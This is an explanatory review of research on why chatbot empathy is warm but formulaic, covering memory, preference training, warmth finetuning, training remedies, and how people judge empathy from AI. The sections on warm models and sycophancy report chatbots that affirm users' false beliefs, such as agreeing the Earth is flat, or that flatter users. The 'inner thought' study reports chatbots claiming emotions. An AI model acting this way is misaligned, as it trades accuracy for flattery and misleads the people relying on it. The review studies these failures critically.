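This makes poor memory easy to overlook. A system that searches only the most recent messages finds the relevant one 95.9 per cent of the time overall, but only 2.2 per cent of the time when it is far back in the conversation. A companion chatbot could therefore seem attentive for weeks and still forget a user's breakup on the day the user's sister gets engaged.

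A chatbot should bring up earlier messages only when they are relevant, so remembering everything wouldn't be enough. The detectors that Behnam and colleagues tested barely beat chance at recognising when an earlier message was relevant. When the researchers called the same messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models referred to them 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when none were needed.

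The sample has only ten people, and two of them account for 73 per cent of the messages. Models produced the labels, and people then audited them. The relevant messages include plain facts as well as feelings. Behnam and colleagues cite a more direct result from ANCHOR, a 2026 test with 2,008 companion conversations, in which recall of the user's state was near chance under all three memory set-ups.

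Users appreciate it when a chatbot remembers what they said. In *SENSE-7*, someone worried about their dog's behaviour had mentioned cutting walks short, and the chatbot referred to this later in the conversation. The user wrote that it "made me feel heard". Yet the GPT-3.5 version in that study, which extracted things to remember before every reply, earned no higher ratings than plain GPT-4 or Llama 2. GPT-3.5 was a weaker model than GPT-4, so the memory may still have helped.

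An accurate memory can also be out of date. Behnam and colleagues describe another benchmark, HorizonBench, in which users' preferences change over time. All 25 models tested on it tended to choose the old preference over the current one. A chatbot that made the same mistake with feelings might console the student about keeping a secret from their parents weeks after the student had revealed it to them.

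## Why are the replies warm but formulaic, and can that be changed?

Preference training is the main suspected cause of warm but formulaic replies, apart from the instructions a chatbot runs under. Researchers have shown some of its effects in models they trained themselves, but its role in commercial chatbots is largely conjecture because companies publish few details of their training.

### How a rater's choice changes a model

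Suppose a model writes two replies to the student who failed statistics. Reply A reads, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard. You could ask your tutor about a retake." Reply B reads, "I'm so sorry. What weighs on you more at the moment, the exam itself or the thought of telling your parents?" A rater compares them and picks A.

Developers can use that choice in two ways. One is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies raters will pick. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula that *HEART* used for its rankings. The chatbot then writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

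The other way, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and works on the pair itself. Training adjusts the chatbot to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))])

Here π(A) is the probability that the chatbot would write reply A to this message, and π₀(A) is the same probability before preference training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot becomes twice as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the loss falls to 0.63. One pair has little effect, but developers train on many thousands of pairs.

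The rater in this example is not the student and has to choose a reply without ever seeing the next message. Reply A is already useful because it offers sympathy and something to do. Reply B's value depends on the student's answer, which could let the chatbot say something much more helpful.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) similarly suspect that people who judge a single exchange tend to agree on accuracy, relevance and clarity, which favours replies that answer immediately. This is plausible, but they did not test it by showing raters the same replies with and without the turns that followed.

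### Does preference training discourage questions?

Shaikh and colleagues tested how often models ask follow-up questions. They took 100 conversations in which one crowdworker comforted another. At each of the supporter's turns, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified the human and generated messages. The human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 in 10.8 per cent. The model had the same conversation history as the person, so a lack of earlier turns can't explain the gap. In chats between English teachers and their students, the human and GPT-3.5 rates were almost equal.

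Another version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained by an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.4 per cent of its messages. The newer training may have reduced the questions, but outsiders can't tell which part of it did so. To find out, Shaikh and colleagues trained their own model, starting with Mistral 7B. They finetuned it on example conversations and then applied DPO, saving ten copies during each stage.

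Finetuning on examples had no measurable effect on whether the model asked, clarified or acknowledged at the same points as people did. During DPO, the model's agreement with people declined for all three. The share of messages containing a follow-up question fell from 20.0 to 16.0 per cent after DPO, while bare acknowledgements such as "I see" rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent. Both changes are in the direction of hollow empathy, but they are close to the margin of error and so less clear than the decline in agreement.

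One possible explanation is in the preference data, where 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. But a language model chose the preferred replies, and the data were not specific to emotional support, so they are weak evidence of what people want when they are upset. Some Llama models that other researchers had trained on people's choices are more relevant. Their agreement with human supporters also fell, by about 40 per cent on average.

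Preference training can also make models ask more questions. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied ordinary DPO to small models, using pairs of replies from emotional-support conversations, and the models came to rely too heavily on questions. The effect therefore depends on which replies the pairs favour. The study by Shaikh and colleagues dates from 2023, and whatever discouraged questions then may not do so now, since GPT-5.1 and recent Claude models asked readily in the four-turn conversations described earlier.

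### Why the replies resemble one another

A preference for comforting replies could explain why they are warm, but not why they are so alike. One likely reason is that training for a high score favours whatever scores best, even by a small margin. If sympathy followed by advice usually scores slightly higher than the alternatives, the model can end up using it nearly every time, even though no rater asked for uniformity. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found this narrowing, called entropy collapse, in models trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from scores.

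Replies may also be formulaic because models increasingly learn from text written by other models. *PEER* gathered public collections of support conversations and discarded more than 23 per cent of the material because it was incoherent, sounded machine-made or wasn't dialogue. It then used a model to rewrite the remaining conversations to make them more varied, but the first attempt gave many of them the same style.

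Either process could help produce the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in models from three companies. They think the models learned it from people, since some people write this way. But their study compared finished replies, so it can't show at what stage of training this habit, one of many that people have, became the models' usual one.

### Rewarding what a reply leads to

If the trouble is that raters judge a reply too early, developers could score it later. *CollabLLM* (2025) does this with what it calls a multiturn-aware reward. After the model proposes a reply, a simulation continues the conversation, and the reply's score depends on how the whole conversation turns out:

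reward of a reply = average of R(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation, given the goal)

R is a score for a complete conversation, and the average covers the possible continuations. Training favours replies that lead to better conversations. The simulation might play out several of the student's possible answers to reply B, such as fear of the father, anger about the course or a refusal to talk. Reply B would earn a high reward if most of those conversations went well, even if A looked better at first sight.

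The method needs a realistic simulated user and a sound way to score a conversation, and both are hard to get for emotional support. A simulated user who always answers politely would make questions look more useful than they are. An LLM judge could score the conversations, but in *SENSE-7*, GPT-4o could barely predict how empathic a conversation had seemed to real users. With a poor judge, the method would only train the model to raise that judge's scores over several turns.

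### Warmer models make more mistakes

Developers could also try training models directly for empathy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied what happens when that training aims at warmth.

Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its content. They told it to use empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and an informal "we". They then finetuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the new replies. People rated the finetuned models' answers as warmer than the originals.

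Next, the researchers gave the original and warm models 1,625 questions with checkable answers on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also asked the questions with an added remark, such as the user saying they felt sad, or with a false belief. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its scores against human scores.

| What the user's message contains | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
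|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the task, so an extra seven points is a lot. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to particular models or conditions, since the average increase on plain questions was under nine points for every task.

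Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. The most useful check was to finetune three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so finetuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently than finetuning.

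This kind of warmth is mostly emotional reaction. The rewriting prompt called for empathy "specific to their situation", but the researchers did not measure whether the warm models understood users any better. One answer suggests that a model can sound warm without responding to what the user said. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a warm Mistral model was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were right and named John Swinney. The question as printed contained no mix-up and no guess by the user, and the leader who resigned was Alex Salmond.

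All five models date from 2024, and a company that trains its models more carefully may be able to avoid the problem. The questions were also not requests for comfort. People rarely mention being sad when they ask about party leaders, although many worried people ask medical questions.

### From comfort to agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. The warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model says it is sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat.

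Ibrahim and colleagues conjecture that warm language and agreement may occur together in the text that models learn from, because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. They also conjecture that raters may prefer a warm reply to a correct one when they can't have both. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since the models they finetuned had already learned from human text and been through preference training. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people prefer sycophantic models, which makes sycophancy hard to remove by training on their preferences. OpenAI did reverse an update to GPT-4o's personality after concerns that it had become more sycophantic.

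But empathy doesn't require agreement. Suppose the student writes, "I failed again, so I'm obviously too stupid for university." A sycophantic reply accepts the conclusion or, if the student wants flattery, calls them brilliant. The reply "Failing twice has made you doubt whether you belong there" interprets the feeling and takes it seriously, but leaves the conclusion open. A chatbot that validates every message in the same way can't separate the feeling from the conclusion, because doing so depends on what the person has said. For this reason, Gueorguieva and colleagues see the fixed template as one possible source of sycophancy.

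Ibrahim and colleagues suggest making models both warm and accurate by rewarding both qualities together or by training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, perhaps from skilled therapists. They did not test either idea.

### Prompting for questions and understanding

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model to respond differently. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions, clarify when necessary and acknowledge feelings. Its follow-up rate in the support conversations rose from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent, well above the human supporters' 27.9 per cent. They call this overeager and conclude that prompting does little to improve a model's timing. That seems too harsh for follow-up questions, where the model's agreement with people rose from 0.12 to 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.36 between two people. But the prompt did not help the model ask for clarification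 at the right moments.

Cuadra and colleagues had proposed explaining the parts of empathy in the prompt. A 2025 study with family caregivers tried something similar, using therapy techniques and sample conversations. Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*, had 28 caregivers talk to four versions of a chatbot in random order, for five minutes and at least eight turns each:

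- Version 1 used GPT-4o with instructions and examples for problem-solving therapy, which helps people define a problem and work out practical steps.
- Version 2 added motivational interviewing, with instructions to reflect and affirm what the caregiver said.
- Version 3 also looked up instructions for behavioural chain analysis, which traces the events, thoughts and feelings that lead to a behaviour.
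- Version 4 used nearly the same prompts as version 3 but ran on Llama 3 70B.

Caregivers rated each version from 0 to 2 on the three parts of EPITOME, and the EPITOME classifier scored the chatbot's replies. These are the average scores:

| Version | Interpretation: caregivers | Interpretation: classifier | Exploration: caregivers | Exploration: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 1.02 |
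| 2 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.46 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.77 | 0.74 |

The caregivers and the classifier disagreed almost completely about interpretation. One caregiver felt understood when version 4 said that caregiving and personal life become so intertwined that a person always feels "on the clock". That is a good interpretation, yet the classifier found virtually none in any version. Its zeros for earlier chatbots are therefore somewhat suspect too.

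Version 4 had the highest average exploration score from the caregivers but the lowest from the classifier. The caregivers judged whether a whole conversation had helped them explore unspoken feelings, while the classifier looked for questions in single replies.

The versions differed significantly in exploration only on the classifier's scores, and they did not differ significantly in interpretation on either set of scores. With 28 people and average ratings already close to 2, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no version without therapy instructions and examples, so it can't show whether these made the replies better than an ordinary chatbot's. But an exploration score of about 1 is far above the 0.04 to 0.18 that Cuadra and colleagues recorded for GPT models, which suggests that a therapy prompt makes a model ask more.

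Some caregivers found version 4 a little scripted and lacking in real curiosity. Prompting may therefore replace one formula with another that contains more questions.

### Working out the feeling before replying

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. *PEER* trains a model to write down an analysis before it replies, in three steps:

1. It identifies the person's problem and whether the conversation is at the stage of exploring, comforting or taking action.
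2. It infers the person's emotion and how strong it is, from the text and sometimes a photograph of their face.
3. It chooses one of eight support strategies, such as a series of gradually deeper questions.

For the student, the analysis might record that they hid a second failure from their parents, that they are probably ashamed, and that the reply should ask a question before giving advice. This could address the earlier problem that models contain information about a feeling but hardly use it in the reply.

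To train the model, Wang, Liu and colleagues recruited 20 annotators, who marked each step as right or wrong and compared pairs of replies. In the data the researchers kept, the annotators agreed more on the steps (a kappa of 0.69) than on the replies (0.56). It may be easier to check a written claim such as "the student feels ashamed" than to judge whether a reply conveys understanding, which even experts often disagree about.

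A reward model trained on these labels gives half a point for each correct step, half a point if the final reply is at least as good as a reference reply, and one point for including all the required parts. Correct analysis can therefore earn three times as much as a good reply, so a model might become good at describing feelings but still answer with a platitude. *PEER* tries to prevent this by having the same reward model score the analysis and the reply together, so it can detect when the analysis calls for comfort but the reply gives practical advice.

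The training also discourages formulaic replies by reducing the reward for those that are too similar to earlier messages or to the model's other attempts. To make the training data more varied, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite conversations to suit different personalities.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that *PEER* did better than general-purpose and specialised models on support benchmarks and in human comparisons, without its replies becoming less varied. These results are encouraging for *PEER* as a whole, but they don't establish that the written analysis caused the improvement, or that the replies contain more interpretation, since people can prefer a reply because it sounds more natural.

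### Choosing what to do before choosing the words

*DecoupledESC* splits the work of replying between two models. The first, a planner, reads the conversation and picks a strategy, such as asking a question or reflecting a feeling. The second writes a reply that carries out that strategy.

Zhang and colleagues used separate models to plan and write replies because ordinary preference training doesn't separate a reply's plan from its wording. Suppose the preferred reply to the student reflects their shame, and the rejected one sensibly asks a question but uses the stock phrase "Do you want to talk about it?" Training on this pair makes the model less likely to use that phrase, but also less likely to ask at all. With separate models, the writer can learn to avoid the phrase while the planner still learns to ask.

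To build the training pairs, the researchers finetuned small Qwen and Llama models on 1,040 human support conversations, collected the models' poor replies and paired them with what the human supporters had written. A language model, guided by examples from three psychologists, sorted the poor replies by type of error. Of the 11,887 poor replies used to train the writer, 4,371 lacked empathy, 3,916 were templates and 3,600 moved on from the person's feelings too early. Another 21,370 pairs trained the planner to choose better strategies.

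By the researchers' measures, separate training produced better replies and a more balanced choice of strategies than joint training. The balance matters because a small model can produce too many questions as well as too few. In four samples of 500 turns, human supporters asked a question in 19 to 22 per cent of turns, while a model the researchers examined selected a question in 24 to 27 per cent.

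One limitation is that the preferred replies came from crowdworkers. In *HEART*, crowdworkers with brief training scored far below the best recent models, so training a strong chatbot to imitate similar workers might make it worse. The approach has so far helped models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### Showing the chatbot's "thoughts"

A chatbot can also seem more empathic without any change to its replies. In *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer, 2025), 188 people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini about a difficult situation with another person. Before each reply, the model wrote an "inner thought" of up to six words, such as "Longing for connection is painful." Half the participants saw these thoughts in a separate box, and the other half saw only the replies.

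Median perceived empathy was rated 64.5 out of 100 without the thoughts visible and 74.0 with them, an increase of 14.7 per cent. The effect size was small. Participants who saw the thoughts did not write significantly more or talk for significantly longer.

The same prompt produced the replies for both groups, so better replies are an unlikely explanation. What the thoughts contained may be part of the explanation, because many named a feeling and so added a short interpretation. But the text also appeared letter by letter and delayed the reply by about a second, which could look like attention whatever the words were. A third group with neutral text in the box would have helped separate the two explanations.

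The thoughts in the box are generated text that the prompt asked for, so despite its name, the box doesn't show what happens inside the model. Some included outright claims of feeling, such as "That makes me feel frustrated". Schmidmaier and colleagues warn that such a display could lead people to overestimate a system's emotional intelligence, and recommend avoiding claims of actual emotion. But their own prompt gave "That makes me sad" as an example, contrary to this advice.

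### Coaching human supporters

Developers can use chatbots to teach people to comfort one another, instead of making the chatbots better at comforting people. This was the main purpose of Kumar and colleagues' experiment, in which 968 people each held three four-minute conversations to support a simulated character. After each conversation, a control group received no feedback, a second group watched two videos of under a minute by a human coach, a third received personal feedback from an AI coach, and a fourth received both.

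An LLM judge scored the conversations. The researchers counted a person as reliably improved only if their score rose from the first conversation to the later two by more than measurement error would explain. The last three columns show the effect on three behaviours, in standard deviations, compared with the control group.

| Group | Reliably improved (%) | Encouraging elaboration | Demonstrating understanding | Giving unsolicited advice |
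|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.9 | – | – | – |
| Videos | 9.0 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.56 |
| AI coach | 21.6 | +0.59 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| Both | 26.3 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −0.88 |

The short videos reduced unsolicited advice as much as the AI coach did, but the coach had roughly three times their effect on encouraging elaboration. Telling people to hold back their advice may be enough to reduce it, but they seem to need feedback on their own conversations to learn to ask a good question.

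Even with both kinds of help, about three-quarters of participants did not reliably improve, though they had received feedback only once or twice. The coach also taught the behaviours that the judge rewarded, which would raise scores even if nobody felt better understood. To check this, independent raters compared pairs of conversations and chose the more empathic one, and their choices matched the improvements in scores. A harder test would be whether participants still ask such questions weeks later, when a real friend is upset.

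Kumar and colleagues report that coaching did not make participants' messages more alike. People can apparently learn from a chatbot to ask more questions and give less advice without copying its template.

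## How do people judge empathy that comes from a chatbot?

A reply that an expert finds formulaic may still please the person who reads it. In studies of perceived empathy, readers who don't know who wrote the replies usually rate a chatbot's as more empathic than a person's. But readers rate the same reply lower if they think an AI wrote it (the label effect).

When people know which replies came from a chatbot and which from a human, their ratings reflect both the label and the content. The chatbot label can lower a reply's rating, but the reply can still be rated higher than a human's because of its content.

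### When readers don't know the author

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. In the most common design, according to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column, people and chatbots respond to short descriptions of someone's trouble, and a separate group rates the responses. The companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, pools results from several such studies. Gueorguieva and colleagues report its estimate as a Hedges' g of 0.54 in favour of AI, based on 19 effect sizes.

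Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, with a small correction for sample size. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, it converts into a probability:

P(AI reply gets the higher rating) = Φ(g / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For g = 0.54, the result is about 0.65, so a person's reply would still win roughly one comparison in three. Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters, who didn't know who had written each reply, gave the psychology-trained writers an average of 3.71 out of 5 and the three models between 4.14 and 4.20.

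The gap is wider in medicine. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies that compared the two on real patients' questions. AI replies scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and dermatologists scored higher in the other two. A slightly different set of 13 studies, all of ChatGPT, had data suitable for pooling. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favour, which corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that the chatbot seems more empathic than the professional.

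The results behind this average varied widely, from a lead of 0.99 for dermatologists over GPT-3.5 to a lead of 2.08 for GPT-4 over hospital staff who handle complaints. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, mostly a single question about how empathic the reply was. The one study with a validated questionnaire found a lead of only 0.15, although it tested GPT-3.5 on just four common patient emails. In all 15 studies, the raters were observers rather than patients judging the answers to their own questions.

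Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares the chatbots' success to the wisdom of crowds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains the comparison with a 1906 livestock fair, where hundreds of people guessed a cow's weight and the average came close because individual errors cancelled out. A model trained on many people's writing may similarly leave out the clumsy or careless things that any one of them might say. If Thornton is right, this process would make the replies more similar to one another as well as more likeable.

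### Against trained crisis responders

The people in these comparisons may not have been very good at comforting anyone. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) tried to find better ones in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. For two of their four experiments, they chose the best five of ten members of the public who had written replies to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. For the other two, they recruited five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4 replied to the same accounts, and 556 people rated the replies in pairs.

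In the second and third experiments, only half the raters saw who had written each reply. The table shows how much higher the AI's replies scored for compassion, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average share of pairs in which raters thought the AI's reply was better.

| Human writers | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown | Preferred AI, hidden (%) | Preferred AI, shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
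| Selected members of the public | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68 | 57 |
| Crisis responders | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74 | 62 |

When raters were told who wrote each reply, the AI's lead shrank by more than half but did not disappear. Part of the drop may have come from raters scoring the human replies higher, since they also learned which replies a person had written.

The crisis responders did no better than the selected members of the public, which suggests that their training didn't help much with this task. They work by telephone, where they can hear a caller's voice, ask questions and respond to the answers. Writing a single message to a stranger who will never reply uses few of those skills. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 wrote more appealing messages than these volunteers, but it didn't test whether GPT-4 was better at supporting people in a crisis.

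### The same words under another name

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) separates the effect of an answer's real author from the effect of its stated author by varying the two independently. The researchers took 65 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers, each with one answer from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told each person that either a doctor or a chatbot had written the answer, which was true for about half of them.

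| Actual author | Told it was a doctor | Told it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

On average across the table, ChatGPT's answers scored about 1.02 points higher than the doctors', and labeling an answer as a doctor's raised its score by about 0.30 points. The label affected the doctors' answers nearly as much as ChatGPT's, so people seem to mark down anything they believe a machine wrote, even when a person wrote it.

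One weakness is that Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or misremembered the stated author, and the remaining groups were uneven, with 978 people who had been told the author was a doctor and only 476 who had been told it was a chatbot. If people who disbelieved the chatbot label were excluded more often, the estimated effect of the label could be too high or too low. The doctors were also volunteers on a forum, with no responsibility for the patients they answered.

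Students who didn't know who had written each answer then coded the answers for 13 features, each from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The biggest difference was that the doctors seemed more rushed (2.42, against 1.11 for ChatGPT), which has little to do with emotion. ChatGPT also scored higher for personalised or active listening (2.41 against 1.56), for collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42) and for validating emotions or expressing concern (1.81 against 1.19). Some of what raters call empathy may be the impression that the writer took their time.

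The people in these experiments judged replies to someone else. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) instead had participants describe a difficult situation of their own and sent each of them a reply from a person or an AI, labelled truthfully or falsely. Participants felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but less heard when they were told a reply came from an AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that these two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by both. Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy* adds that the label effect was weaker among people with a positive attitude to AI.

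*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how labeling a reply as human or AI changes people's reactions to it, with nine studies and 6,282 people. In Study 1a, which *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* sets out to repeat, participants shared a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. Some believed an AI was writing it and others believed another participant was, but an AI wrote every reply. Those who thought a person had answered found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Because no human wrote any of the replies, the studies measure only the effect of the label and can't show whether people write better or worse replies than an AI does.

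Rubin and colleagues found the same effect with short and long replies, different delays and different language models. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that their human partner had used an AI also gave lower ratings. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This matters for hollow empathy because chatbots supply warmth most readily, and people seem to devalue warmth more than understanding when they know it comes from an AI. This fits the interviews by Cao and colleagues, whose participants mostly doubted that a chatbot could care but still credited it with understanding.

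*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found only limited evidence of a label effect in two experiments on relationship advice, with 641 and 500 participants. Perhaps people care less about who is speaking when judging advice than when they want comfort.

### Choosing a person anyway

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. Participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to tell their father how much they loved him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", received a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first, second and fourth studies.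 The third study reused GPT-4 and human replies collected by Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

| Study | Participants | Human replies written by | Chose human (%) | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Student research assistants | 57.1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Selected public and crisis responders | 62.1 | 0.18 |
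| 4 | 148 adults | Members of the public | 58.4 | 0.26 |

The lead in the first study is for several ratings combined, while in the others it is for empathy alone. In the fourth study, which was the most realistic, participants wrote about six of their own experiences, chose a source for each, and came back later to read replies to one or two of them.

Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox". It is less paradoxical if people want something besides quality from a reply. They may have been choosing authenticity or a feeling of connection to the writer, and the AI did not reliably beat good human replies on either. Friendship can't explain the preference, because the people in the study were all strangers, although Cameron suggests in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that many of us would accept a less skilful reply from a close friend.

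Another proposed reason is effort. The psychologist Anat Perry argues that human empathy is valuable partly because it demands something of the giver, which shows that the other person matters. Participants did rate replies that seemed to have taken more effort as more empathic, and this link was stronger for human replies. Yet in all four studies they thought the AI had made more effort, perhaps because a long, careful reply looks effortful whoever wrote it. Wenger and colleagues aren't sure what participants meant by effort, since some may have judged the AI as if it were a person.

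The preference for people was also fairly mild. Participants chose the AI around four times in ten, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter chose it most of the time. With up to 20 choices and no penalty for either option, some probably tried both decks out of curiosity, so the percentages may not reflect what people would do if they were upset and had to pick one. The ratings are also hard to compare, because participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen. For example, someone who chose the AI for a work problem and a person for a bereavement was rating replies to different kinds of trouble.

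The third study lends some support to Thornton's comparison with crowds. When Wenger and colleagues replaced ordinary human replies with selected ones, the AI's lead nearly disappeared. The situations and the AI replies also changed, so the better human replies may not be the only reason. Still, chatbots seem to have a much bigger advantage over the average person than over people who write well.

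### Better company, less empathy

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in another paper called *The Illusion of Empathy*. They analysed 155 written conversations in which crowdworkers discussed a news article, 59 with another crowdworker and 96 with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Everyone then rated their partner.

| Rating of the partner | Human | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Had genuine empathy (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
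| Felt similar emotions (0–4) | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Could see the rater's point of view (0–4) | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Could identify with the situation in the article (0–4) | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Closeness (1–6) | 4.23 | 4.28 |

The chatbots scored significantly lower on all four measures of empathy, and the gap was smallest for seeing the rater's point of view. Closeness did not differ. Participants also rated the overall quality of some conversations on a five-point scale, and Liu and colleagues estimate that talking to a chatbot raised that rating by more than a point. That figure may overstate the typical difference, because the chatbots' advantage was greatest when people perceived little empathy and shrank as perceived empathy rose. People apparently expect less empathy from a chatbot and don't think much worse of the conversation when it is missing.

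### Why the results differ

Several features of this study could explain why it reversed the usual result. One is that its raters had taken part in the conversation, whereas most raters in other studies read replies to other people. But being the recipient can't be enough by itself, because recipients in Yin and colleagues' study felt more heard by AI replies, and those in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study rated the AI higher even though they knew it was an AI.

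Knowing the source probably mattered. The experimenters never announced that some partners were chatbots, but each chatbot message began with "Bot:". In the other studies, accurate labels only reduced the AI's lead or cancelled it. The label may have had a larger effect in Liu and colleagues' study because they asked whether the partner had *genuine* empathy and had experienced similar emotions. Someone who thinks machines feel nothing has to answer no, however perceptive the conversation was, but could still agree that a reply "was empathetic", as Wenger and colleagues' participants did.

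Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the same conversations without telling it which partners were chatbots, and it rated the humans higher (4.98, against 4.10 for the chatbots). This suggests that the label isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o's ratings hardly correlated with the participants' own (0.07 overall), and it could guess which partner was a chatbot 61 per cent of the time.

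The chatbots' instructions are another likely cause. They limited each message to two sentences and discouraged apologies. If the user said hello, the chatbot had to ask about the article rather than how the user was feeling. Those rules suppress much of what chatbots usually do to sound empathic. Length generally seems to help. *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies tend to get higher compassion ratings. One study in the review by Howcroft and colleagues found that ChatGPT's full answers were rated significantly higher than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers were not.

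Still, length can't fully explain why people usually rate chatbots' replies higher. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, GPT-4 Turbo's replies were on average as long as the human ones, but readers found them more empathic. *HEART* limited both people and models to three sentences, and raters preferred the models' messages somewhat more often.

That leaves the length of the conversation and its subject. A chatbot has more chances to repeat itself or miss a point over 15 turns than in one reply. The participants in Liu and colleagues' study were also discussing somebody else's misfortune in an old news story, so they had no trouble of their own for a partner to understand. Two people who have read the same sad article can share a reaction to it, and that is perhaps the kind of empathy a chatbot is least able to offer convincingly.

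Nobody has yet varied all these conditions in one experiment. The most plausible explanation is that several of them worked together, particularly the visible label and the questions about genuine feeling. The study is good evidence that people may deny a chatbot has empathy while enjoying its company, but much weaker evidence that chatbots comfort people less well than humans do, since no participants were asking for comfort.

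### When the display grates

The same sort of sentence can comfort one person and irritate another, and ratings don't explain why. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues asked 100 employees of an American technology company what they thought of a GPT-4o chatbot that had helped them look at a stressful situation differently. One said it was "trying too hard, like mimicking empathy but not quite getting there". Another called the mimicry annoying, and a third didn't trust software that can't feel emotions. But one participant found a message "kind" while knowing it was automated, and another could tell it was a bot and still felt it was trying to understand.

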